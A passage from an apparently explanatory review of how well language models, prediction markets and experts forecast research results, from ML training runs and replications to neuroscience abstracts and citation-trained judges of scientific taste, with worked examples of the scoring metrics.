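This comparison comes from only one environment, with 320 past results. Using the same 320 results, the nearest-neighbor method reached 0.78, which beat every language model without them, so most of the improvement comes from the data. The language model raises this to about 0.9 and does much better than the nearest-neighbor method when the data come from other systems.

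The data are also expensive. At the average cost of an experiment in this environment, the 320 past results took about 5,700 GPU-hours, or $17,000. A group that has already run the experiments for other reasons gets the data at no extra cost, provided it kept the results of the ones that failed. Each prediction then costs about 40 cents, compared with roughly $127 for a typical experiment at the prices Wang and colleagues use.

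### Predicting the next score

Jaffe and Sherburn tested prediction on logs from their benchmark, in which a model or a human expert works on a research problem by proposing experiments one at a time, and a separate coding agent runs them. They took 1,173 experiments from 120 attempts at four problems and asked various models to predict each experiment's score. Each model was given the problem, the proposed experiment, and the earlier experiments from the same attempt with their scores.

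The four problems use different scales, so the raw errors are not comparable. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore divide each error by how much the scores had been moving. If y is the actual score, p the predicted score, and d the average absolute change between consecutive scores earlier in the attempt, the scaled error is

e = min(2, |p − y| / d).

Suppose the earlier scores were 0.50, 0.54 and 0.52. The changes are 0.04 and 0.02, so d is 0.03. If the model predicts 0.55 and the experiment scores 0.535, the scaled error is 0.015/0.03 = 0.5. The cap of 2 keeps a few very inaccurate predictions from dominating the average.

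A model has to beat two rules that require no understanding of the proposed experiment before it can show that it understood anything about it. Always predicting the last score gives an average error of 0.608, and always predicting the best score so far gives 0.561. Repeating the last score would give an error of about 1 if scores kept moving by the same amount, so 0.608 suggests that scores change less as an attempt goes on, although the cap also lowers the figure a little.

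Even a perfect predictor would make errors, because repeating an experiment with a new random seed changes the score. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate this minimum error at 0.211, or somewhat higher if the coding agent's choices also vary. They report that models have closed about half the gap between the last-score rule's error and this minimum, which puts the lowest model error near 0.41. The share is about 43% when measured from the best-score rule, which is harder to beat.

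The error has fallen by about 0.05 a year since GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2024. Jaffe and Sherburn extrapolate that models will have closed 90% of the gap by October 2030, with a 95% interval from October 2029 to December 2031. They fitted a curve that has to end at the noise floor, so they assume that models will eventually reach it and estimate only when.

Two features of the data limit the comparison with Wang and colleagues. Every predictor saw at least two earlier scores, so the test cannot separate what a model already knew from what it read in the log. Jaffe and Sherburn also removed experiments that the coding agent failed to carry out, so their predictors never had to foresee that an experiment would not work at all, which a researcher would want to know beforehand.

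### Forecasting a run that has already started

A researcher can watch the start of a training run and stop it if it looks bad. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* tests this judgment on 682 public training runs. The forecaster sees the first 20% of a run's curve, along with the run's settings, description and code, and predicts the curve at eight later points. Seeing the early curve makes this easier than predicting results before a run starts.

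The study scores each forecast by comparing its average error with the error from repeating the last observed value. If the forecast's error is r times as large, its skill on that run is 1 − r. Across several runs, skill is 1 minus the geometric mean of the ratios. With ratios of 0.5 and 0.32, the geometric mean is √0.16 = 0.4 and the skill is 0.6. With ratios of 0.5 and 2, the geometric mean is 1 and the skill is 0, so doubling the error on one run cancels out halving it on another.

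The test set contains 150 runs each from pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and 232 runs that members of the public had uploaded to the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The table compares GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, with the best method that only extrapolates the curve.

| Runs | GPT-5.6 Sol | Best curve fitter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.65 | 0.55 |
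| Reinforcement learning | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| Community uploads | 0.30 | 0.07 |

On pretraining runs, a program given no information about the experiment did as well as GPT-5.6 Sol, so predicting a smooth loss curve well is weak evidence of research judgment. Reinforcement learning runs are more informative because their reward curves are noisy and the early part is often misleading. Claude Opus 5 did best on these runs, scoring 0.43, but it scored only 0.33 without the experiment's description, settings and code.

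To test whether models can anticipate what the loss curve does not yet show, the team trained a small model 72 times. In half of the runs, a code change froze the model's word representations, but only after the part of the run that the forecaster saw. The runs formed 36 pairs that differed only in this change, and the team asked which run in each pair would end with the lower loss. GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 got all 36 right, while picking the run that was ahead at that point was right 46% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol also predicted that the change would raise the loss by 0.098, and the measured increase was 0.116.

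All 36 pairs test the same change, so a model could get every pair right without broader foresight, just by knowing that freezing these representations early hurts. Opus 5 was right on 73% of another 33 pairs, in which the runs differed in how they lowered the learning rate towards the end.

Failures were much harder to foresee. The team compared 100 runs that eventually failed with 200 similar healthy ones. Shortly before the failure, the two leading models ranked a failing run as riskier than a healthy one about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When monitors were allowed false alarms on one in five healthy runs, only one caught at least half of the failures, and it used the same measurement that the team had used to label many of the runs as failed.

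The study's results also match those of Wang and colleagues on what improves a forecast. Adding the complete curves of three related past runs to the prompt cut GPT-5.6 Sol's error by 39%, even though none of the three came from the same set of experiments as the run being predicted. Adding three random runs barely changed the error. When the team instead let models work as agents, with Python, the files and a literature search, the cost rose 2- to 18-fold and skill changed by at most 0.11.

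Here too, a simpler method could use the same information. A curve-fitting program given the same three past runs reached a skill of 0.82, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.80. Relevant experience improves prediction in both studies. A language model is needed to use that experience mainly when it comes from a system that differs in ways a similarity score doesn't capture.

One result is closer to the skill of choosing which problems to work on. The team used the progress of AI research agents on 100 tasks to predict which tasks would improve most from then on. For a single agent's attempt, no forecast beat assuming that its score would stay the same. But when GPT-5.6 Sol saw the first fifth of every attempt at each task, its ranking of the tasks had a Spearman correlation of 0.72 with the improvement that followed. The next best method reached 0.54, though the intervals for the two correlations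 overlap.

### Putting the experience into the weights

Tea Leaves also trained models on past outcomes, which Wang and colleagues did not. It fine-tuned two small open models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, on between 918 and 8,727 public training runs to predict the rest of a run's curve from its early part. The smaller model's skill rose from 0.58 to 0.69 on pretraining runs and from 0.18 to 0.61 on fine-tuning runs, about level with Opus 5. The larger one reached 0.73 and 0.71. Training took little more than an hour on a single GPU.

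Some of the training runs were related to the test runs, so the team also tested the models on 129 newer runs from people whose work was not in the training data. The smaller model scored 0.72 on these, against 0.74 for both GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5. But a conventional decision-tree method, which uses numbers and no text, scored 0.76. The smaller model may therefore have learned mostly how loss curves tend to continue.

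On reinforcement-learning runs, no trained model in this comparison beat repeating the last value, and more training data made predictions worse. The larger model's skill fell from −0.08 with the smallest training set to −0.64 with the largest. With descriptions and code added, it fell only to −0.32. Most of the added runs were pretraining runs, so the model may have learned patterns that do not suit noisy rewards. A later version reached a skill of 0.22 on reinforcement learning, but on development runs rather than the test set.

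*MLE-World* (2026) reports a model trained to predict what happens when a computer runs a machine-learning program written for one of a fixed set of engineering tasks. The trained model predicted these outcomes more accurately than much larger models that had only a prompt. Many of the scores were predictable from the task alone, since programs for the same task tend to score alike. The trained model also had an advantage in predicting the causes of failure, which were not predictable from the task alone because changing a single line of code can produce a different error. It was weakest on programs that ran out of time.

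Training on outcomes can therefore improve these predictions, at least for the kinds of runs and programs a model has practiced on. It is still untested whether a model trained on the gains from many environments can judge changes in one it has never seen, which is the case that matters most for taste. Wang and colleagues call this test the natural next step, and would compare the trained model with a general model that reads the same records in its prompt. Their results make this a demanding comparison, because Opus 5 already ranks changes in an unfamiliar pretraining environment with a correlation of 0.73 without any such training.

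## Predicting experiments and replications in other sciences

Years before anyone asked a language model to predict research results, psychologists and economists were betting on the results of other people's replications, which repeat a published study with new data. These bets show how well people who know a field can predict its results, and the replications provide outcomes that a model can train on. But each replication takes far more time and money than a short training run, so few exist.

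### Betting on replications

*Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled four forecasting projects that covered 103 findings in psychology, economics and other social sciences. Researchers first completed a survey, giving each finding a probability of replicating. They then traded in a prediction market for ten days or two weeks. Each contract paid one token if the finding replicated and nothing otherwise, and the organizers exchanged the tokens for money at the end. A trader who thinks a finding has a 70% chance of replicating expects its contract to pay 0.70 tokens on average, so she should buy if the price is 0.40. Her purchase raises the price, and the closing price serves as the group's forecast.

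Gordon and colleagues counted a closing price of 0.5 or more as a prediction that the finding would replicate. The table's last column shows how many findings one would get right by always answering "yes" or always answering "no", whichever is right more often.

| Project | Findings | Replicated | Market right | Survey right | Same answer every time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reproducibility Project: Psychology | 40 | 15 | 28 | 23 | 25 |
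| Experimental Economics Replication Project | 18 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Many Labs 2 (psychology) | 24 | 11 | 18 | 16 | 13 |
| Social Science Replication Project | 21 | 13 | 18 | 18 | 13 |

Overall, the markets were right on 73% of the findings and the surveys on 66%, while giving the same answer every time would have been right on about half. The traders were too optimistic, since the average closing price was 0.63 and only 49% of the findings replicated. In economics, the market did no better than predicting that everything would replicate.

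The markets had their clearest lead in Many Labs 2 and the Social Science Replication Project, and better labels may be part of the reason. Many Labs 2 ran each replication at many sites. The Social Science Replication Project kept collecting data until it had a 90% chance of detecting an effect half as large as the original. The other two projects had about a 90% chance of detecting an effect of the full original size, so they were more likely to miss a real but smaller one. A forecaster who correctly believed in such an effect would then be marked wrong. This explanation is a guess, since most of the projects covered only about 20 findings.

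A much simpler rule does nearly as well as the markets. It predicts that a finding will replicate if its original p-value, the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no effect, was below 0.005. Replication Index's *Predicting Replication Outcomes*, a critical response to Gordon and colleagues, finds little difference between this rule and the markets, but adds that the rule also fails often. Some of what the traders knew may therefore already have been in the original p-value.

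### What counts as a successful replication

The largest recent set of replications comes from SCORE, a program funded by DARPA, the US defense department's research agency. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that the program sampled claims from 3,900 social and behavioral science papers published between 2009 and 2018. Teams completed replications for 164 of these papers, about 4%.

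*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports replications of 274 claims. The teams found a statistically significant effect in the original pattern for 55% of the claims, or for 49% of the papers when each paper counts once. The typical effect fell from a correlation of 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications.

The 49% figure depends on what counts as success. The study applied 13 criteria, and the success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. The lowest rate came from asking whether the original effect fell within the replication's confidence interval. The highest came from pooling the original and new data, which favors success because the original data already supported the claim. A replication that finds a real but much smaller effect can therefore succeed under one criterion and fail under another. A model trained on these labels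 learns to predict success under whichever criterion its trainers choose.

The program sampled papers at random, but teams could replicate only those they had the money, equipment and expertise for, so the replicated studies are not a random sample either. Psychology made up 24% of the sampled papers and 35% of those with completed replications. The teams also tested only positive results, so a model can't learn from these labels to recognize a mistaken null result.

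*Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* reports that two groups of human forecasters made predictions for 3,000 papers but had only 37 suitable replications to check them against. Replication Markets, which used surveys and prediction markets, had a median accuracy of 73%. The repliCATS project, which used structured group discussions, had 68%. The Center for Open Science gives 76% and 78% for the two projects, which are the results of each project's best-performing measure.

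Both projects also had a median AUC of 0.76. The AUC is the probability that a forecaster gives a higher score to a randomly chosen finding that replicated than to one that did not, so guessing gives 0.5. With 37 replications, an accuracy of 73% has a 95% interval of about 59% to 87%. The results agree with those of the earlier markets, but there are too few replications to show which method is better.

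### Training on replication outcomes

Three SCORE teams built AI systems to replace the human forecasters. Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026) explain in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* that the teams designed these systems to predict expert judgments because they had many judgments but few replication outcomes. The systems matched the distribution of expert judgments modestly well but could not predict which claims would replicate. Imitating experts therefore did not give the systems even the experts' limited ability to predict replication.

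The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025) gave teams replication outcomes to train on. For each new claim, the teams received its text, details of the article and, where available, the effect size and p-value. They estimated the probability that the claim would replicate, and the organizers graded their estimates using the Brier score.

To understand the results, it helps to split the Brier score into three parts:

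Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − resolution.

If a share r of the claims replicates, the uncertainty is r(1 − r), which is close to 0.25 when about half do. The calibration error is the average squared gap between each stated probability and the replication rate among claims given that probability. Resolution is the average squared gap between those replication rates and the overall rate r.

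Suppose half of all claims replicate. A model gives half of the claims a 0.7 probability of replicating and the rest 0.3, but the actual rates in the two groups are 60% and 40%. The resolution and the calibration error are both 0.1² = 0.01, so they cancel and the Brier score is 0.25, the same as for always predicting 50%. The model has learned something about which claims replicate, but its probabilities are too extreme. With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, it would have scored 0.24.

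The challenge ran for three rounds. The last two rows compare the claims to which the teams gave the highest and lowest probabilities.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teams | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Claims scored | 132 | 130 | 41 |
| Teams whose best model scored below 0.25 | 0 | 15 | 8 |
| Replication rate, top fifth minus bottom fifth | 4 points | 45 points | 32 points |
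| Replication rate, top fifth | not reported | 78% | 61% |

In the first round, every team would have done better by answering 50% to everything. The organizers then released that round's outcomes for training, and in the second round every team's best model beat that baseline. A preprint on these two rounds, also titled *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, reports that the median AUC rose from 0.53 to 0.66 and median accuracy from 51% to 63%. The second-round figures are still below those for the human forecasters, although the sets of claims differ.

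The extra training data may have caused the improvement, but the comparison does not isolate its effect, because seven of the 15 teams in the second round were new and the returning teams had had time to change their methods.

Some of the gain disappeared in the third round, which used claims from a separate replication project on health behavior. In *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, the organizers' report on that round, Tyner attributes the decline partly to lower resolution and perhaps more to worse calibration. The claims that the models rated most likely to replicate did so much less often than forecast. Forecasting skill learned in one area may transfer poorly to another, but a set of 41 claims is also small enough for luck to matter. The Center for Open Science wants models to score consistently below 0.20 before it considers them workable for evaluating research.

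People have trained models on replication outcomes, but the Center for Open Science's challenge does not show whether fine-tuning a language model on them works, because teams could use language models, agents or any other automated method. The supply of labels is also small. The Center started with 300 curated outcomes from a database of just over 3,000 replication effects, and the first round added up to 132 more. By comparison, Wen and colleagues had 6,000 training pairs.

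### Reproducibility is a different label

Training on reproducibility would be much cheaper than training on replication. A result is reproducible if the same analysis of the same data gives it again, while a replication needs new data. Economists blur this distinction by calling the data and code published with an article a "replication package", although the package only lets others reproduce the calculation.

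Language models can already do much of the work of checking published results. Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026), in *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, gave Claude Opus 4.7 the data and a central claim from each of 180 studies and had it write and run the analysis. Among the 169 studies where it produced a usable estimate, it reached the original conclusion in 80% but closely matched the size of the effect in only 24%. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, ran a similar system on 4,452 replication packages. It flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices. This produced thousands of labels without any new data, though a flag does not mean the main finding is wrong.

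The label also depends on whether the check starts from the raw data or the final dataset. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) covers 64 recent articles from a leading psychology journal. Independent teams could fully reproduce 58% of the articles from the authors' final dataset, but only 28% from the raw data. Much of the difficulty came from the steps between the two, such as excluding participants and constructing variables.

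Reproducibility labels cannot replace replications, because a calculation can be correct even when the effect it describes arose by chance in the sample. SCORE also tested robustness, meaning whether other reasonable analyses of the same data lead to the same result. The Center for Open Science reports that the program's measures of repeatability and credibility were only weakly related. A model trained to predict reproducibility might learn to spot careless data handling without learning much about which effects are real.

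### Language models in place of participants

Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, tried to predict replications without training on any outcomes. They had four language models play the participants in 14 studies from Many Labs 2, of which 9 had replicated and 5 had not. In one study, people said whether they would travel 20 minutes to save $20, and they were more willing when the discounted item cost $30 than when it cost $250.

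For each experimental setup, the team collected 1,000 answers from a model and ran the same statistical tests on them that the human replication used. If the answers showed a significant effect in the same direction as the original study, the team counted this as a prediction that the study would replicate.

The paper reports F1 scores of up to 77%. F1 combines precision P, the share of positive predictions that are correct, with recall R, the share of actual positives that the method finds:

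F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

The 77% is an F1 score, which depends heavily on which outcome counts as positive. Here "positive" means that the study replicates. Mistral 7B, a small open model, got this score on the 11 studies for which it gave usable answers. Seven of the 11 had replicated. The model's answers implied that six would replicate, and five of those six had, so precision is 5/6, recall is 5/7 and F1 is 0.77.

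Always answering "replicates" gives a precision of 7/11 and a recall of 1, so F1 is 0.78. It also scores 0.78 on all 14 studies. The paper's headline result is therefore no better than giving the same answer for every study.

F1 is a harsh measure here because it gives no credit for correctly identifying failures, which was the point of the exercise. Mistral identified three of the four failures, while the constant answer identified none. Mistral was right on 8 of 11 studies and the constant answer on 7. A difference of one study is very weak evidence, especially since the team tried 15 combinations of model and temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are. Many Labs 2 published its results in 2018, so they may have been in the models' training data.

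The simulated participants were also too much alike. The usual measure of effect size in these studies is

d = (mean of group 1 − mean of group 2) / standard deviation.

If almost every simulated participant gives the same answer, the standard deviation is close to zero and a small difference produces a very large effect size. At low temperatures, the team found effect sizes as high as 21.6, while no effect in Many Labs 2 exceeded 2. Raising the temperature made the answers more varied but also produced more nonsense.

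A more direct approach is to ask a model what an experiment will find. Saynova and colleagues cite two 2024 studies of how well language models forecast social-science experiments, one by Hewitt and colleagues and one by Lippert and colleagues. Unpublished experiments test these forecasts best, because the model cannot have read the results.

### Choosing between a real and an altered abstract

BrainBench, an early benchmark for predicting neuroscience results, gave language models an easier task. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, took abstracts from 2023 issues of the *Journal of Neuroscience* and made a second version of each, changing the result substantially but keeping the abstract coherent. The test-taker had to pick the original.

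The models did not answer a question. The team instead measured each version's perplexity, which is how surprising a text is to a model. For a text of N tokens, it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(token | all earlier tokens)).

If a model gave every token a probability of 1/10, the perplexity would be 10. The team counted the version with the lower perplexity as the model's choice. If the original had a perplexity of 8.1 and the altered version 8.4, the model would be right. The team used the size of the difference as the model's confidence.

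The models averaged 81.4% accuracy and the 171 human experts 63.4%. Counting only answers from the top fifth of experts by self-rated expertise on each question raised human accuracy to 66.2%. The rank correlation of question difficulty was only 0.15 between models and experts, compared with 0.75 between one model and another. All of the models are now old, and some had only 7 billion parameters.

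This is easier than forecasting an untried experiment, for several reasons. The test-taker sees the true result next to one false alternative, while a researcher has to think of the possible results herself. The authors also wrote the abstract after they knew the result, so the background, the choice of details and the closing sentence may all hint at it. Altering one version may also leave traces in the wording.

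Luo and colleagues ran a test that bears on the last of these. When the models saw only the sentences that differed between the versions, their accuracy fell sharply. They could still see any clumsy wording in those sentences, so such wording cannot explain most of their success. The models must have used the rest of the abstract, but the test cannot show whether they reasoned from the methods or picked up hints from the framing.

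Memorization does not seem to explain the results either. The models did no better on abstracts from early 2023 than on later ones, even though the earlier abstracts were more likely to have appeared online before training. The abstracts also lacked the statistical signs of memorization that the team found for the Gettysburg Address.

The team then trained Mistral 7B further on 1.3 billion tokens of text from neuroscience papers from 2002 to 2022, and its accuracy rose. This training used no scored predictions, so training on a field's literature can improve this kind of prediction without labelled outcomes, which is useful where few exist.

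### Predicting results without seeing them

*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) sets a task much closer to real forecasting. Experts read papers published after March 31, 2025, and wrote 405 questions about experiments in 33 subfields of physics, chemistry and biology. Each question describes the setup and the measurements, and the task is to predict the outcome. About 40% are multiple choice, 32% require a free-form answer and 28% require a number within an accepted range. The work took 7,380 hours and $336,000, or about 18 hours and $830 per question, even though other people had already run the experiments.

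The 15 models scored between 14% and 26%, and a separate group of experts scored about 20%. These scores are low partly because many questions are hard to guess correctly. But guessing on just the multiple-choice questions, which have three or four options, would give an overall score of 10% to 13%, so the weaker models were not far above guessing.

Background knowledge selected by experts raised the models' accuracy by about three points on average, while background that the models generated themselves usually lowered it. Restating facts that a model could already supply also helped, so part of the difficulty was working out which facts mattered, a skill arguably closer to research taste than factual knowledge is.

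Models and experts also rated, from 1 to 5, how feasible it was to predict each outcome without running the experiment. Experts were right on about 5% of the outcomes they rated least feasible to predict and about 80% of those they rated most feasible. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% whatever rating they gave, and their ratings of confidence and difficulty were no more informative about their accuracy.

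Sehwag and colleagues found that the models were more accurate on questions whose outcomes experts had rated as more feasible to predict. The models' own feasibility ratings did not identify those questions.

### Calibration and the decision to skip an experiment

Knowing which predictions to trust matters more than average accuracy when a laboratory wants to save money by skipping experiments. Suppose two forecasters each predict the results of 100 proposed experiments and get 20 right. The first marks 20 experiments as predictable and gets 16 of those right, but only 4 of the other 80. The second is right 20% of the time whatever his stated confidence. If the laboratory skips the 20 experiments a forecaster is most confident about and relies on the predictions, it will get 4 results wrong with the first forecaster and about 16 wrong with the second.

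The same reasoning gives a rule for when to skip. Let C be the cost of running an experiment, L the loss from acting on a wrong prediction and a the probability that the prediction is right. Skipping is worthwhile if

(1 − a)L < C, or a > 1 − C/L.

If an experiment costs $1,000 and a mistake costs $4,000, the laboratory should skip the experiment only when the prediction has more than a 75% chance of being right. Only the first forecaster passes this threshold, on 20 experiments. Raising the second forecaster's accuracy to 40% on every experiment would double his score on a benchmark, but the laboratory would still have to run them all.

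A calibrated forecaster also helps with the remaining experiments. If she says she cannot predict a result, the experiment will probably teach the laboratory something, provided the question is worth answering.

The BrainBench models were right more often when they were more confident, which seems to contradict the SciPredict result, but the two studies measured confidence differently. Luo and colleagues calculated it from the probabilities that the models assigned to each text, while Sehwag and colleagues asked the models to rate themselves. A model's probabilities may therefore contain usable information about its reliability that does not appear in its self-ratings. Sehwag and colleagues chose self-ratings partly because many commercial models do not expose their probabilities. Later models may rate themselves better than the newest ones in the SciPredict study, which were GPT-5.2, Claude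 Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

Training on outcomes with a proper scoring rule is a natural remedy, but the replication challenge suggests that calibration learned this way may be fragile. Calibration was good in the second round and got worse in the third, when the claims came from another project. A laboratory would need to check a model's calibration on experiments like its own before letting the model decide which ones to skip.

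## Citations, publication decisions and authors' choices as labels

A replication can show whether an effect is real, but not whether the question was worth asking. A field may take years to decide whether it was, so several groups have trained or tested models on proxy labels, which are available sooner and in far larger numbers than replications.

| Proxy label | What it records | When it becomes available |
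| --- | --- | --- |
| Citation count | How often later papers refer to the work | Grows over months and years |
| Review score | What a few reviewers thought of the finished paper | Months after submission |
| Journal tier | How selective and respected the journal that accepted the work is | At publication |
| Authors' stated future work | What the people who did the project would do next | With the paper |

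All four proxies record what people did or thought, which depends only partly on the merit of the work. How useful a proxy is for training taste depends on what else influences it and whether a model can detect those influences in the text it reads.

### A judge trained on citations

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, define the potential impact of a paper p as the total number of citations it can expect,

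I(p) = E[c₁(p)] + E[c₂(p)] + E[c₃(p)] + …,

where c₁(p) is the number of new citations in the first year after publication, c₂(p) the number in the second, and so on. Taste, in their terms, is the ability to judge which ideas have more potential impact and to propose such ideas. This makes taste measurable, but only by assuming that expected citations are the right thing to predict.

Nobody can observe an expected total, so the labels use the citations that papers have received so far. The team started with 2.1 million papers that researchers had posted on the preprint archive arXiv by the end of 2024. They paired papers from the same subfield and a similar date, because older papers have had longer to collect citations and some fields cite more than others. If c_hi and c_lo are the higher and lower counts, they kept a pair only when

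c_hi − c_lo ≥ 8 and (c_hi − c_lo)/c_hi ≥ 0.3.

A pair with 18 and 10 citations qualifies, but a pair with 120 and 100 does not, because the gap is only 17% of the higher count. This filtering left 720,341 training pairs, of which 83% are from physics and 10% from computer science.

Tong and colleagues trained a model called Scientific Judge, which reads the titles, abstracts and publication dates of two papers. It reasons in writing, then picks the paper it predicts will have more citations. The reward is 1 for a correct pick and 0 for a wrong one, and training compares eight attempts at each pair. They call this reinforcement learning from community feedback, because the labels come from a research community's behavior rather than from paid raters. They also used the judge to train an idea generator, Scientific Thinker.

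The main test has 1,000 pairs of papers that were not in the training data. The papers in each pair differ by at least 32 citations, and the less cited one has at most half as many as the other, so the citation gaps are wider than in training. A second test uses 904 pairs of papers from 2025. The table gives order-consistent accuracy in percent, and the number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

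| Model | Main test, untrained | Main test, trained | 2025 papers, untrained | 2025 papers, trained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5.3 | 61.9 | 23.3 | 66.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 28.0 | 72.8 | 25.1 | 65.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.2 | 76.6 | 47.1 | 68.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 58.2 | 79.9 | 56.1 | 72.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 63.5 | 81.5 | 59.3 | 73.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 58.1 | 77.3 | 64.7 | 80.9 |
| Qwen3-30B | 69.7 | 82.7 | 71.7 | 83.1 |

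Larger models did better, and accuracy rose steadily with the amount of training data. The smallest models' large gains came largely from learning to give the same answer in both presentation orders, so Qwen3-30B's 13-point gain is better evidence of learned judgment.

GPT-5.4 Thinking, an OpenAI model not trained on this task, scored 81.6% on the main test. The best trained judge scored 1.1 points higher, about one standard error on 1,000 pairs. Training on citations therefore brought a small open model level with a leading commercial one, but there is little evidence that it made the small model better.

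### Later years, other fields and reviewers' scores

The two Qwen3 judges were as accurate on papers from 2025 as on older ones, while all but the smallest of the Qwen2.5 judges got worse. The trained Qwen2.5-32B fell from 82.7% to 70.7% in computer science, but only from 79.4% to 77.7% in physics, with the same minimum gap in citations. Alibaba released the Qwen2.5 models in September 2024 and these Qwen3 models in the summer of 2025. One possible explanation is that predicting citations takes current knowledge of what researchers in a field are excited about, which goes out of date fastest in fast-moving fields. This is a guess, because the two families also differ in other ways.

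The test on 2025 papers is also a little easier than real forecasting. The citation counts behind the training labels appear to date from about December 2025, so they include citations from the year the test covers. A judge trained in January 2025 could not have learned from those citations.

To test transfer between fields, Tong and colleagues trained separate judges only on computer science. This raised Qwen3-30B's accuracy on physics pairs from 64.4% to 70.9%, while training on all fields raised it to 81.2%. But Qwen2.5-32B was about as accurate across all fields after training on computer science alone (81.8%) as after training on everything (81.5%). For that model, 600,000 physics pairs added almost nothing, which suggests that it had learned something general or had mostly learned the format of the task. On 160 pairs of biology papers from another archive, training raised Qwen3-30B's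 accuracy from 65.0% to 70.6%, a gain small enough to be due to chance.

The judges also predicted reviewers' preferences. Training on citations raised Qwen3-30B's accuracy from 76.8% to 88.5% on 611 pairs of submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. These pairs are easy, because the team kept only papers on which confident reviewers largely agreed, then paired papers from the top tenth by average score with papers from the bottom tenth. The median gap was 6.1 points on a ten-point scale. The result shows that the judge can tell very good submissions from very bad ones, but most real decisions are between ideas that are much closer in quality.

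Accuracy also rose, from 78.1% to 86.3%, on pairs labelled by Altmetric scores, which measure attention in social media, news and policy documents. That transfer is harder to interpret, because it would happen whether the judge had learned to recognize good work or work that attracts attention.

### Why did TastyBench find so little?

TastyBench, a small benchmark from December 2025, seems to contradict these results. It covers 38 papers from early 2024 on improving language models' reasoning with reinforcement learning, and ranks them by how quickly they gained citations over their first 15 months (citation velocity). A language model reduced each abstract to a paragraph about the core idea, leaving out the results. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 then ranked the papers by comparing these paragraphs two at a time. All of them did poorly, and none of the three prompts helped.

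Lack of training is probably not the main reason. GPT-5.4 Thinking had no special training either, and neither did the original Qwen3-30B, which scored 69.7% on Tong and colleagues' main test, where consistent guessing would score 50%. Some models may have recognized famous papers by their titles, which don't appear in TastyBench's summaries. But Qwen3-30B scored 69.6% on papers that appeared after its release, so recognition cannot be the whole explanation.

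The size of the citation gap matters a great deal. *PreScience* (Ajith, Singh and colleagues, 2026) is a forecasting benchmark built from 98,000 AI papers, and one of its seven tasks is to predict how many citations a paper will collect in its first 12 months. The task sets no minimum gap, so it includes the many papers with similar counts. The best method came from an AI agent that had 12 hours to design and test approaches. The method's forecasts had a Spearman correlation of 0.53 with the actual counts and an average error of 4.3 citations, when the average paper received fewer than six.

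Pairwise accuracy can be estimated from this correlation. Suppose that forecasts and outcomes, on a suitable scale, follow a joint normal distribution. A Spearman correlation of 0.53 then corresponds to an ordinary correlation r of about 0.55, and the chance of picking the more cited of two random papers is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π ≈ 0.69.

If the two papers' outcomes are d standard deviations apart, the chance is

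Φ(rd / √(2(1 − r²))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With r = 0.55, this gives 59% for papers half a standard deviation apart, 68% for papers one apart and 82% for papers two apart. Citation counts are not normally distributed, so these figures are rough. They do show that a forecaster no better than the one in PreScience could match the accuracy of Scientific Judge if the test contained only pairs with wide gaps.

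TastyBench has the opposite design, using only papers on the same narrow topic with at least 20 citations each, which removed the easiest comparisons. With only 38 papers, the standard error of a correlation near zero is about 0.16, so the benchmark could also fail to detect a modest ability.

The inputs probably matter too. Scientific Judge's input includes full abstracts, which usually mention results. For 25 of the TastyBench papers, longer summaries of the method, still without results, helped little. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was given the whole introduction and methods section, which often discuss the results, its correlation rose to 0.525, about as high as the best one in PreScience. Nobody has tested a citation-trained judge on closely matched pairs with the results removed, so the effect of the gap can't yet be separated from the effect of the inputs. Taste requires judging without results,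 because someone choosing a project doesn't have any yet.

### Equal merit, unequal visibility

The main objection to citation labels is that citations track visibility, prestige and fashion as well as quality. Drawing on a 2018 review of research about science, Trehan and Chopra (2026) argue in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* that such metrics capture the visibility of authors and labs, the prestige of venues and network effects more than quality.

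PreScience gives some idea of how well reputation alone predicts citations. A conventional statistical model that used only the authors' publication records and the citation counts of the paper's main references reached a correlation of 0.37, compared with 0.46 for a model that used only the title and abstract. Ajith and colleagues connect the first result to research on cumulative advantage, the tendency of recognized scientists to gain further recognition. But authors with strong records may also do better work, so the 0.37 does not measure unfairness. Adding the publication records and citation counts to a model that already used the text of the paper and of related papers raised its correlation only from 0.50 to 0.51.

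Unequal visibility can make one of two equally good papers look better. Suppose two papers of equal merit appear in the same month and subfield, and each relevant researcher who reads either one has a 2% chance of citing it. Paper A comes from a famous laboratory and is read by 3,000 such researchers, while paper B is read by 1,000. The expected counts are then 60 citations for A and 20 for B. The gap of 40 is two thirds of the higher count, so the pair would pass even the strict filter in Tong and colleagues' main test, and A would be labelled the better paper.

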